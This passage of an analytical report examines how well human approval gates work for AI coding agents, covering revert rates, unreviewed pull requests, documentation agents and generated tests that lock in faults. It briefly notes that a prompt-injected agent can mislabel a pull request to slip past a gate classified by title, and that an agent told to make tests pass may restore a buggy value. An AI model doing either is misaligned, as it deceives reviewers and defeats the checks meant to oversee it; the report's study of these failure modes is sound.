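The revert figure may also be too low, because Adams and colleagues count reverts against all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not land. Some of those may never have landed at all, so they could not have been reverted. The revert rate among landed changes may therefore be more than a third of the ordinary rate.

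Meta also relaxed a threshold from P25 to P50, and Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not make the system less safe. The wider threshold may well be safe, but the totals they report are not enough to establish this. They report that RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible changes, but they do not give the earlier approval rate or separate revert and incident rates for the periods before and after Meta relaxed the threshold. They also acknowledge that other rules may have changed at the same time.

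Incidents and reverts are also poor measures for documentation. A wrong sentence in a manual rarely causes an outage, and whoever finds it often corrects it without reverting the original change.

### What projects leave unreviewed

Where a project has no written rules, its merges still give some idea of which changes the maintainers treat as trivial. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined this in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), collecting the pull requests of 2,860 public GitHub projects with at least ten stars and both human and agent authors.

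In the projects that merge pull requests without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests got no human review, compared with 41% of their refactoring changes and 25% of their bug fixes. The share varied much less for human-written changes, from 8% for new features to 14% for changes to automatic checks. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that projects choose which agent changes to review based on how risky they seem.

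The 69% is not a rate for all agent-written tests on GitHub, because the breakdown describes only a minority of cases. In the typical project, almost all merged pull requests had a human review. Agarwal and colleagues do not say how many projects or pull requests the breakdown covers, or give a figure for documentation. The differences might also come from the projects rather than the tasks. If the projects that review least use agents mostly for tests, tests will show a high rate even if nobody there considers them safer than bug fixes. Comparing tests and bug fixes within the same project would help settle this.

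If the pattern is real, these projects are most likely to skip review for tests. Meta, by contrast, requires a person's approval for any runbook with "test" in its name.

Projects have also become stricter over time. Across the whole sample, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human-written ones. Among projects with agent pull requests, the share that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Meta, by contrast, loosens its checks as a source builds up a good record.

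Some of the added review may be light. Averaged across projects, 40.1% of agent pull requests were reviewed only by the person who opened them, usually the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% of human-written pull requests.

Maintainers' decisions to accept or reject agents' changes show a similar pattern. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) finds that projects merge agents' changes to documentation, automatic checks and build files most often, and their performance improvements and bug fixes least often. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that merge rates have since declined, gradually for documentation and much more sharply for tests. One explanation it offers is that maintainers grew more cautious about changes that can bring hidden dependencies or extra maintenance. If so, experience has made them less willing to treat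 tests as trivial, while their view of documentation has changed less.

### How much a task's name reveals

One objection to rules based on the type of task is that the type is a poor guide to its risk. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* gives an example. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, tested its AI reviewer on old pull requests, and the reviewer flagged a one-line text change as incorrect. The engineers assumed the reviewer was wrong, but the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. A policy that let text changes through without review would have missed the error. This is a single case from a company promoting its own system, but it is plausible.

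Refactoring also sounds safe because, by definition, it leaves a program's behaviour unchanged. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) ran Pylint, which checks code for errors and poor style, on agents' refactorings. Of the 239 merged pull requests with usable results, 129 (54%) added at least one new warning. Most of the warnings were about style, missing documentation and how files import other code, and 73 of the 129 pull requests also removed old warnings. The harm was probably small, but calling a change a refactoring did not guarantee cleaner code.

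The results for performance improvements are more worrying. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 performance changes that agents wrote and maintainers merged. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower at its main job. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests never reached. Someone who read only the changes' titles would have expected all 30 to make the program faster without changing its behaviour.

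Organisations also disagree about what the same name implies:

| Kind of change | Treated as low-risk by | Needs a person under other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Vercel, Greptile, cubic | README and similar files, under GitHub's default protection |
| Tests | Vercel, Greptile, cubic | Runbooks with "test" in the name, at Meta |
| Configuration | cubic, for small edits | Infrastructure and automatic checks, at Ona |
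| Logging | AWS, for adjustments to an agent's logging settings | Audit logs, at Ona |

Some of these rules are compatible because audit logs differ from ordinary debugging logs. But a reviewer can't tell from the word "logging" on a pull request which kind the agent changed.

The agent often writes the pull request title itself, so a gate that classifies changes by title relies on the agent's description. That description may be careless or, after a prompt injection, deliberately misleading. For example, a pull request labelled "docs" may not change any documentation.

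A change's label is still a useful guide to risk, because a typical documentation change is less dangerous than a typical change to the login code. A project with limited time for review should look at the login code first. But when a tier skips review, nobody reads the exceptions in it. If one "docs" change in 200 also altered a build file, an organisation that merged 1,000 "docs" changes a week unread would merge about five changes to build files with them.

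A team can use a change's label to pick candidates, then check by another method that they are trivial. For documentation, the `allowed-files` limit can do much of this checking with almost no effort. For code, a change in an ordinary folder can affect distant parts of the system, so Meta's combination of a track record, a risk score and a reading of the edit is more convincing than any label.

### Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

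European law also exempts certain kinds of task from its strictest rules, though it classifies whole AI systems instead of single changes. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, in which an AI system normally counts as high-risk and brings extra duties for the company that provides it. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or rights. To qualify, the system must meet one of four conditions, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises:

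- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of an activity that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the sensitive areas.

Freshfields, another law firm, gives converting unstructured information into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. An agent that copies the dates of previous jobs from applications into a table might therefore qualify for the exemption. An agent that also ranked the applicants would not, because the ranking could influence who gets the job. An agent that updates a software manual normally falls outside Annex III, so it doesn't need the exemption.

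The exceptions cover systems that perform a modest task but still affect a serious decision, the same problem raised in the objection to task names. Burns Media notes that a system that profiles people in these areas is always high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines also call for a narrow reading of all four conditions. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system loses the exemption if it is part of a larger system, including a system of agents, whose combined output materially influences a decision about a person. A company therefore can't avoid the rules by dividing a hiring decision among five agents and calling each one's work preparatory. Freshfields adds that a component may stay outside the high-risk class if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

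The guidelines were still a draft in mid-2026. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 23 June as the end of the public consultation, with a final version to follow. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to delay them. It entered into force on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

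Unlike Ona's engineers, a provider may classify its own system under Article 6(3). Burns Media says a provider that does so must document its assessment and register the system before putting it on the market. A provider should check both duties against the amended Act.

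## How well does the arrangement work for documentation updates?

Vercel, Greptile and cubic all treat documentation as low-risk, so it is a natural first job for an agent behind an approval gate. An article on GitHub's blog describes one such setup in detail. The ten-person team behind Aspire, Microsoft's tools for building applications whose parts run on several machines, hands documentation updates to an agent.

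### The Aspire team's pipeline

Aspire's code and its documentation website are in separate repositories. Before the team used an agent, an engineer would finish a feature, and weeks later a writer would notice it, read the code and ask the engineer what had changed. By then the engineer was busy with something else, and sometimes the feature had already shipped without documentation.

Now a run starts whenever someone merges a pull request into the product's main branch or one of its release branches:

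1. An ordinary script, with no AI in it, chooses the target branch in the documentation repository. It first checks the pull request's milestone, a GitHub marker that here names the release a change belongs to. A change for version 13.4 goes to `release/13.4`. Without a milestone, the script tries the milestones of linked issues, then the pull request's own target branch, and finally falls back to `main`.
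2. The agent reads the changed lines and the linked issues, and decides whether users need new documentation.
3. If they do, the agent writes it and requests a draft pull request, which the separate write job opens.
4. The write job asks the engineer who reviewed the feature to review the draft as well, and posts a link to it on the original pull request.

The agent never merges anything. The choice of reviewer is probably the best part of the design, because the draft goes to someone who has just read the code it describes. A `CODEOWNERS` rule based on file paths does not ensure this.

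Between 3 May and 2 June 2026, the team merged 396 product pull requests, and the agent ran once for each. It drafted documentation for 82 of them and decided that the other 314 needed none. The team merged all 82 drafts, 38% of them within a day of the product change and 96% within a week. The median delay was 44.8 hours.

The first version of the agent did worse, and the team closed 9 of its 69 pull requests (13%) without merging them. The agent had been documenting internal changes that users would never see, such as adjusted automatic checks or reorganised logging code. The team then tightened the definition of a user-facing change in the agent's instructions and added examples of changes to ignore.

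### Accuracy or light review?

According to GitHub, the 100% merge rate shows that the agent picks the right changes to document. The improvement is too large to be luck, because if each draft still had a 13% chance of being closed, the chance that none of the 82 would be closed is about one in 100,000. The new instructions probably reduced the number of unnecessary drafts, unless the engineers had become more willing to merge them.

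But a draft can cover the right change and still describe it incorrectly. A reviewer can reject a page about internal logging after a glance at its title, but has to compare the text with the code to find a wrong default value. The nine early closures show that reviewers were willing to reject a draft, but not that anyone checked the text for accuracy.

A merge rate also doesn't show whether reviewers corrected a draft before merging it. If 10 of the 82 drafts contained a false statement, the merge rate would be 100% whether the reviewers corrected all ten or missed them all. GitHub doesn't report how many drafts the reviewers edited or how many pages needed a correction later. The 44.8 hours are also weak evidence of how much work the reviewers did, because most of that time may have been spent waiting.

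*Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a similarly perfect record at Amazon, where a group of agents maintains the documentation of a service for A/B tests, experiments that compare two versions of a product. The agents found 92 gaps in 43 days, and a person had to approve each fix. The agents' task list marks all 92 as fixed, most of them in a single batch at the end. Someone who approves dozens of fixes together may well read each one less carefully. Masoero did not measure the reviewers' time, so it is also unclear whether the system saved any work overall.

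Masoero tested whether the new text helped. One of the agents, which answers support questions from the documentation, used the updated pages to answer 35 questions again where it had not been highly confident in its first answer. A panel of AI judges, which did not know which answer was newer, preferred the newer one in 25 cases and the older one in 10. The test is narrow because it reused the questions that had exposed the gaps. Still, unlike a merge rate, it measures how useful the pages are to their reader.

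### GitHub's own documentation workflows

GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* gives merge rates for several agents that maintain documentation at GitHub itself:

| Workflow | Task | Merged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Documentation Updater | Brings pages into line with the code | 57 of 59 | 97% |
| Glossary Maintainer | Keeps the list of terms current | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Multi-device Docs Tester | Finds layout faults on phones, tablets and desktops | 2 of 2 | 100% |
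| Documentation Unbloat | Shortens wordy pages | 88 of 103 | 85% |
| Documentation Noob Tester | Finds steps that would confuse a newcomer | 9 of 21 | 43% |
| Slide Deck Maintainer | Updates presentation slides | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Much of the spread probably comes from how open-ended the tasks are. The Daily Documentation Updater starts from a change already made to the code, and few maintainers would object to updating the documentation to match. Shortening a page is more a matter of taste, since a maintainer may want to keep a sentence the agent cut. The Noob Tester has even more room to propose things nobody wants. GitHub describes it as exploratory and says some of its ideas are too ambitious to carry out immediately.

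Little can be concluded from the smallest samples. With two merges out of five, the true merge rate for slides could be anywhere from about 5% to 85% at the 95% confidence level, and GitHub does not explain the three failures.

A low merge rate can therefore be acceptable for an agent whose job is to suggest improvements, as long as the maintainers have time to read the suggestions. GitHub also argues that AI-written documentation needs review but is far better than having none, which it says is often the alternative. That argument depends on the text being mostly right, and merge rates don't measure accuracy.

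### Documentation compared with other tasks

In *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of public projects merged 82.1% of agents' documentation changes, compared with 66.1% of new features, 66.0% of bug fixes and 61.5% of test changes. Only routine maintenance had a higher rate, at 84.0%. The study used 7,156 closed pull requests from AIDev, all from projects with permissive licences and all with at least one review or comment from someone other than the pull request's creator.

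Pinna and colleagues suggest that agents do better on well-structured tasks, but they caution that projects may also review documentation less strictly. They exclude changes merged without a review or comment, though a single short remark is enough for a change to be included.

*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* offers some evidence on how strict the review is. It covers AIDev's whole curated subset, including pull requests that nobody commented on:

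| Agent | Documentation merged | Features merged | Human comments per documentation change | Human comments per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 92% | 81% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Claude Code | 75% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Cursor | 74% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Devin | 71% | 54% | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Copilot | 61% | 38% | 1.85 | 1.67 |

Documentation by Codex, Claude Code and Cursor received fewer comments than their features, as one would expect if people read it less closely. Codex wrote about two thirds of the documentation changes, and these averaged one human comment per fifty pull requests. But documentation by Devin and Copilot received more comments than their features, and maintainers still merged it more often. Light review therefore can't fully explain documentation's higher merge rate.

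Comment counts are a rough measure of care in any case, because a reviewer can leave three comments about wording without opening the code.

### "Documentation" changes that alter other files

Merge rates by task also depend on the task labels, which a language model assigned in AIDev. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues, 2026) checked which files the documentation pull requests changed, using 1,478 by agents and 519 by people, all from projects with more than 500 stars.

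| Files changed | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation files only | 48.7% | 47.8% |
| Documentation and other files | 22.3% | 35.6% |
| No documentation files | 29.0% | 16.6% |

Yamasaki and colleagues suggest that the agents are breaking a convention that reserves the "docs" label for changes to documentation alone. Some of the mismatch may instead come from the study's method. The language model may have mislabeled some changes. The study also identified documentation files by their extension and folder, so a correction to a code comment would count as a change to another kind of file.

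Even so, about half of these pull requests changed a file outside the documentation, whether an agent or a person wrote them. A team that waives review for "docs" changes therefore also needs to restrict which file paths those changes can touch.

In the same study, Yamasaki and colleagues looked for signs that people correct what agents write. They found 119 files in which a person's commit followed an agent's, and compared the number of lines the agent had added with the number the person then deleted. The person deleted no lines in 41 of the files (34.5%) and more lines than the agent had added in 17 (14.3%).

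The 34.5% covers only the 119 files that a person edited later, so it doesn't measure how much of agents' documentation goes uncorrected. Agents and people both edited just 3.7% of all the files in the study. An edit without deletions doesn't prove that the agent's text was right, because the person may have been adding an unrelated paragraph. When a person did delete lines, someone other than the agent may have written them.

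The paper also reports a figure of 86.8%, which it defines in two ways. In the introduction, it is the average share of agents' line edits "in source code" that developers accept. In the results, it is the average share of added lines that survive in files where the agent added more lines than the person deleted. This second average excludes the 17 files with the heaviest deletions. If none of the agent's lines in those files survived, the average over all 119 files would be about 74%.

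### How often the text is wrong

Checking whether documentation is accurate requires a person or program to compare it with the software. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale for user documentation written by agents, using 292 tasks built from open-source projects. In each task, an agent received the project's files from before an update, along with either a code change or a report of a gap in the documentation. The agent had one attempt to write the update or decide that the project needed none.

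Other language models scored the results against a list of requirements for each task, such as stating which of two settings takes precedence. The strictest requirements covered defects that would each be reason enough to send a change back, including a materially false description of the product or a missing step that the reader needs. The main test included 82 tasks that required documentation. GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex did best of the seven agents, producing a patch free of such defects for 39.0% of those tasks. The lowest-scoring agent did so for 20.7%.

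Liu and colleagues also sorted the faults in 1,267 of the agents' patches. A patch could have several:

| Fault | Share of patches | What could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out something the reader needs to finish the task | 45.5% | Someone who tries the task |
| Describes a real feature wrongly | 36.6% | Comparison with the code |
| Leaves a related page out of date | 13.3% | A search of the other pages |
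| Invents a command, feature or guarantee | 6.1% | Often, running the command |
| Gives an example that does not work | 2.5% | Running the example |
| Breaks links, markup or site conventions | 0.9% | A link checker or site build |

These error rates are for patches that no person had reviewed, not for published documentation. The agents also worked without internet access. The standard was demanding, and Liu and colleagues found critical defects even in some documentation that people had written and merged, including a deployment command that failed because of a stray slash. They don't give an error rate for human writers on the same tasks, so the results can't show whether agents make more mistakes than people.

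Two authors work for Promptless, which sells documentation agents and might benefit if general-purpose agents look weak. The scoring model's results matched human judgments on 93.9% of 330 requirements, but one author had settled disagreements among the human judges.

DoGBench makes Aspire's record harder to interpret. If Aspire's agent wrote as many faulty drafts as the agents in the benchmark, its reviewers either corrected many of them or merged pages with serious faults. Aspire's tasks may also be easier than the benchmark's. Many of its updates add a new option to a reference page, and its agent follows written guidance on the site's style.

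### What automatic checks catch

Automatic checks are good at finding mechanical faults. passo.uno's *What I've learned designing agentic workflows for docs* (2026) describes how a technical writer combines an agent with three ordinary tools. Vale checks the text against style rules, Lychee tests links and Codespell finds misspellings. The tools run first, and the agent then removes their false alarms. The writer recommends this order because the tools detect mechanical faults more reliably and far more cheaply than a language model. People start the reviews and approve any proposed fixes.

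Some projects also run the examples in their documentation, but this is harder for longer procedures. Liu and colleagues tried turning documentation into tests and found the failures difficult to interpret. A test could fail because the new text was wrong, but also because of an older page, a missing program on the test machine or a false assumption in the test itself.

Liu and colleagues counted more than ten times as many wrong descriptions of real features as broken examples and broken links combined. The gap may be smaller, because they did not run every example or use a link checker and could have missed some mechanical faults. Even so, passing every link and spelling check probably rules out only a small part of the possible faults in a draft.

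One example of the kind of statement that gets through involves Helm, a program for installing software on clusters of computers. An agent wrote that version 4 uses a method called Server-Side Apply by default when installing or upgrading. This is true for new installations, but software installed with Helm 3 keeps the older method after an upgrade unless the user switches it. The sentence contains no bad link, misspelling or invented feature. The agent explained the exception further down the page, but a reader who stopped at that sentence would be wrong about the default for software installed with Helm 3.

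Liu and colleagues traced such errors through the agents' run records. In 33.1% of the runs, the agent stopped before it reached the decisive code or test and made a plausible assumption instead. In 5.7%, it relied on the wrong source, as the backup project's agent did with `--retain`.

A more ambitious check compares statements in the documentation with the code. Baek, Krampf and Pradel (2026) point out in *READU* that often no program can be run to settle whether a sentence is true, so a checker needs some other fact to compare it with. Their system reads each new commit. One agent looks for contradictions between the documentation and the project's files, and another compares the documentation with outside facts, such as the current features of a package the project uses. A third model filters the alerts.

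Baek and colleagues ran the system on 6,000 recent commits from six well-known projects, including the Linux kernel. It found 244 real errors and raised about one false alarm for every three of them. It also wrote correct repairs for 217 of the errors, and cost less than a cent per commit. In one case, Linux developers had renamed a field from `mmap` to `mmap_prepare`, but a guide still used the old name. Replacing every `mmap` in the guide would have been wrong, because elsewhere the word referred to an operation that had kept its name. Linux's reviewers had missed the error, and the project's maintainers later merged the system's repair.

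These commits were not specifically the work of agents, so the 244 errors don't show how often agents write false documentation. Baek and colleagues also had no complete list of the errors in the 6,000 commits, so the share that the system missed is unknown. Because one alert in four was wrong, such a checker is better suited to advising a reviewer than to blocking merges. It would point the reviewer to a particular sentence and the code that contradicts it.

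### Deciding whether to write anything

In the Aspire pipeline, a person sees only the changes for which the agent drafts documentation. If the agent wrongly decides that a change needs none, there is no draft to review, so the mistake gets past the approval gate.

The seven agents in DoGBench recognised between 79.3% and 96.3% of the changes that needed documentation. If Aspire's agent performs within that range, and all 82 of its drafts were necessary, it missed between 3 and 21 updates among the 314 changes it passed over. This is only an illustration, since Aspire's changes and instructions differ from the benchmark's. The team could estimate the actual number by having an engineer read a random sample of the 314.

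The opposite mistake is an unnecessary draft, which can be common even when the agent is usually right, because most code changes need no documentation. Liu and colleagues estimate that for every routine pull request that needs documentation, about six do not. At that ratio, if an agent recognises a share *r* of the changes that need documentation and leaves alone a share *s* of the others, the share of its drafts that are necessary is *r*/(*r* + 6(1 − *s*)).

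Claude Opus 4.8 found 79.3% of the necessary updates and correctly left alone 85.7% of the changes that needed none, so about 48% of its drafts would be necessary. GPT-5.5 missed fewer updates but correctly left alone only 28.6% of the changes that needed none. About 18% of its drafts would be necessary, and reviewers would have to reject the rest. These percentages are approximate, partly because some changes that Liu and colleagues classed as needing no documentation may have needed it.

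Gao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?*, found a similar problem when they studied 25,511 pull requests from 714 popular projects. Their system recommends which parts of a README need an update. Fewer than 1% of the pull requests included a README update, and the best version of the system found half of those updates. With updates that rare, about 28% of its recommendations would match an update the developers had made.

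However, some of the apparent false alarms were correct. In a follow-up on 20 projects, Gao and colleagues examined recommendations for pull requests that had not changed the README, where somebody edited it later. They judged that 21.5% of these recommendations had identified an update the developers had missed, or 6.1% on their strictest reading. The developers' record is therefore an imperfect standard for judging an agent.

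Aspire's 82 merges without a closure look unusually good compared with these results. Its more precise instructions may have solved most of the problem, or its engineers may merge unnecessary pages because the pages seem harmless. But Liu and colleagues argue that such pages make useful guidance harder to find and that somebody has to maintain and translate them.

Some documentation gaps also can't be found by watching for code changes. At Amazon, a user asked why a long analysis had disappeared. The support agent suggested plausible causes from the documentation, but in fact maintenance had restarted the computer, and the restarted job had then hit a time limit that the documentation didn't mention. At least 62 of the 92 gaps that Masoero reports came from support questions like this one. Another Amazon agent watched for code changes that made the documentation out of date, much as Aspire's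 does, but it covered only some of the code and found none of the 92 gaps.

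## Are generated tests as harmless as they look?

Tests look even safer than documentation. A test is a small program that runs part of the product and compares the result with an expected value. Users never receive it, so a bad test can't crash their software, and a maintainer can delete it at any time. Vercel, Greptile and cubic treat test changes as low-risk, and GitHub suggests test coverage as one of the first coding jobs to give an agent.

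But tests are also part of the approval gate for every later change, because reviewers and automatic systems approve changes partly on the basis of passing tests. A test that accepts faulty code lets faults through. If a test expects faulty behaviour, it fails when someone corrects that behaviour, which makes the correction harder to approve.

### A test that protects the wrong discount

Suppose an online shop's specification gives members 15% off, but a developer typed the wrong rate and the code takes off only 10%. A member who buys something for €200 pays €180 instead of €170. No test runs this function. The team asks an agent to raise test coverage, the share of the code's lines that the tests run. The agent reads the function, works out what it returns, and writes a test:

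```python
def member_price(price):
    return price * 0.90

def test_member_price():
    assert member_price(200) == 180
```

The test passes, and if the older tests run 40 of the pricing code's 50 lines, it raises coverage from 80% to 82%. A reviewer sees a short, tidy test marked as passing, but 15% doesn't appear anywhere in the pull request.

After 1,000 such orders, the shop has overcharged its members by €10,000, and one of them complains. A developer changes 0.90 to 0.85. The function now correctly returns €170, but the test still checks for €180, so it fails and branch protection blocks the merge. The developer has to find out whether the fix or the test is wrong, and the test looks like evidence that somebody chose 10% on purpose. A careful developer will check the specification and correct the test, but one in a hurry, or an agent told to make the tests pass, may restore the 10%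 discount.

Testers call the source of a test's expected values its oracle. Here the agent used the code as the oracle, so the test could only confirm what the code already did. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) examined 24 Java projects and found that tests written by language models mainly capture a program's actual rather than intended behaviour.

### Four filters for generated tests

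In 2023, Meta built TestGen-LLM, an early system for screening generated tests. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system wrote extra tests for Instagram and Facebook and put each one through three filters. The paper's percentages come from a trial on two Instagram products.

1. The test must build, meaning that it compiles together with the rest of the code. 75% of the generated tests did.
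2. It must pass five times in a row. This removes tests with wrong expected values and "flaky" tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. 57% of the original tests were left.
3. It must add coverage. This removes tests that repeat what older tests already do, and it left 25%.

The second filter also throws away any test that fails because it found a real bug. Alshahwan and colleagues accept this loss because a failing test is more often wrong itself, and the system can't tell the two cases apart.

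The coverage filter shows that a test runs a line of code, but not that the test would fail if the line were wrong. Mutation testing, a possible fourth filter, checks this directly. A tool inserts a small deliberate fault, called a mutant, and runs the tests again. A test that now fails has "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is the share of usable mutants that the tests kill. Some mutants are unusable because they change the program's text without changing what it does. For example, no test can detect a swap from `price * 0.90` to `0.90 * price`.

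Here is what the four filters would do to three possible tests of the discount function:

| Filter | Expects €180 (wrong) | Expects €170 (right) | Checks only that the function returns a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Passes five times | Stays | Removed | Stays |
| Adds coverage | Stays | | Stays |
| Fails when a tool changes 0.90 to 0.80 | Stays | | Removed |

Only the wrong test remains at the end. The second filter discards the correct test because it fails on the faulty code. Mutation testing then removes the weak test but keeps the wrong one, because it also treats the current code as correct. If the tool happened to change 0.90 to 0.85, it would insert the correct rate, and the wrong test would be credited for rejecting it.

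The filters are still useful. At Meta, the first two spared reviewers the 43% of generated tests that didn't build or didn't pass reliably, and mutation testing can remove tests that check almost nothing. The reviewer still has to check whether the expected value is right.

### Meta's move from coverage to mutants

Meta's next system, ACH, creates faults first and then generates tests to catch them. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes its use for privacy. A language model rewrites a piece of code to include a bug like one that caused a privacy problem before. If the existing tests miss the bug, ACH prompts the model to judge whether the new version really behaves differently, and then to write a test that passes on the original code and fails on the faulty version.

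| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Classes (units of code) examined | 10,795 |
| Mutants generated | 31,677 |
| Mutants that built and passed the existing tests | 9,095 |
| Mutants the model judged to behave differently | 4,660 |
| New tests that caught a mutant | 571 |

Of the 571 tests, 277 added no line coverage, so TestGen-LLM would have discarded almost half of them. A test can run a line that older tests already run, but with an unusual value that exposes a fault. A team with the resources for mutation testing should therefore report coverage without requiring every new test to raise it. ACH's tests killed 15% of the mutants and TestGen-LLM's killed 2.4%, although the comparison favours ACH, which wrote its tests for those mutants.

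Meta's engineers accepted 73% of the tests from both systems at organised review events. Messenger reviewers accepted 90% of ACH's tests, and WhatsApp reviewers accepted 56%. Foster and colleagues suggest that the two teams have different cultures. If so, the acceptance rate depends on the reviewers as well as the quality of the tests.

Both systems keep a test only if it passes on the current code, so either could have kept the wrong discount test. Meta has since tried tests that are meant to fail. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a "catching" test passes on the code before a proposed change and fails after it. Someone then asks the engineer whether they intended the difference. Suppose the shop's code once gave a 15% discount and a later change accidentally cut it to 10%. A test generated from the older code would have checked for €170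 and failed on the new version, so the engineer could have caught the mistake before the merge.

Becker and colleagues analysed 22,126 generated tests, used rules and AI judges to discard likely false alarms, and contacted engineers about 41 of the remaining test failures. Eight were real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. Engineers said that dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes. The team then discards the test, so it has no lasting effect, whereas a wrong test in the permanent collection can obstruct a fix years later.

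### How often tests lock in a fault

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often a model writes tests like the wrong discount test. The researchers took 145 merged pull requests from three Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and inserted small faults into the changed code. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but another test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, then wrote a test for each faulty version without seeing the correct one. The researchers ran every test on both versions.

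| Kind of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforces the fault | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Reveals the fault | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Does not notice the fault | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

A filter like Meta's, which keeps only passing tests, would remove every test that reveals a fault. Among the tests it kept, the share that enforce a fault would rise to 21% for SciPy, 11% for Qiskit and 29% for pandas.

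These rates apply only to code with a hidden fault, and most changes don't have one. If one change in 20 had a hidden fault, about 1% of the accepted tests would enforce a fault, assuming SciPy's rate. The faults were also artificial, and a stronger model with access to the specification might do better. Still, in this experiment the model was at least three times as likely to write a test that enforced a fault as one that exposed it.

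In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing optional setting, so calling the function in the ordinary way raised an error. The generated test required the call to raise an error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests checked for an error. A reviewer with little time could therefore start with tests that require ordinary input to fail.

Such tests rarely start catching the fault as the project changes. Charoosaei and colleagues put each fault into the later versions of the project and reran its test. By the end of the recorded history, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed with the fault present, and nearly all the others had dropped out because developers had rewritten the code. The developers' own later tests exposed 36% of the faults in SciPy but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

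### Weak assertions and stand-ins

Other generated tests do no harm to a later fix but give false reassurance. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes one that GPT-5.4 wrote for paperless-ngx, a program for managing documents. It tested the function that processes incoming mail on a mailbox whose messages the program had already seen, where the right answer is 0. To measure the test's strength, the benchmark replaced the whole function with `return 0`, and the test still passed. The benchmark's analysis found that agents usually test what a function should do and rarely test what it should leave alone.

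*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) calls a passing test vacuous if it still passes after an empty stub replaces the real code. It defines the vacuous-test rate as the share of passing tests that are vacuous. A team could check for vacuous tests before running full mutation testing, since the check needs only one altered version of the code.

One remedy for the discount problem is for the agent to write tests from the specification rather than the code. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) tried this and found that the tests were often weak. Tests written by OpenAI's Sol model had a mutation score of 25.5% when the model received a detailed specification, but 4.0% when it received the developers' own documentation, which is often brief and incomplete. So the agent can learn from a specification that the discount is 15% only if somebody included it.

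Mutation scores vary greatly with the task. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports about 89% on short programming exercises, where the model sees the code and gets feedback on the mutants it missed. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) looked at tests that agents wrote while fixing bugs in real Python projects. Only about 5% of the mutants were caught by the agents' tests but not by the developers'. That gain is modest, but the developers' tests included those written for the same fixes, which a project wouldn't have if it left testing to an agent.

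Some evidence is more favourable to generated tests. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) used mutation testing on a few Python projects and found Claude's tests no weaker than people's. In one of the projects, nobody knows how much people had guided or rewritten Claude's tests, so the result may partly reflect human work. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) labelled 11.58% of agents' assertions (the lines that compare a result with an expected value) "ambiguous or unclassified", compared with 1.46% of people's, but found that agents covered a wider variety of edge cases. Some of the unclassified assertions may be sound ones that the study's method did not recognise.

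A test can also pass without checking much if it uses mocks, which are stand-ins for real components. A test of the shop's checkout might replace the payment service with a mock so that running the test doesn't charge a card. But if the test also replaces `member_price` with a mock that always returns €170, it will pass whatever discount the real function gives.

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. The study did not assess whether each mock was necessary, so it does not show that agents use too many.

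### What agents submit and what maintainers accept

In *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) found that, in AIDev's curated subset, the share of agents' pull requests that add or change a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Much of the rise comes from Codex, whose rate went from 31% in May, when it first appears in the data, to 58% in July. Devin made all the pull requests in the January sample, and its rate was still only 34% in July.

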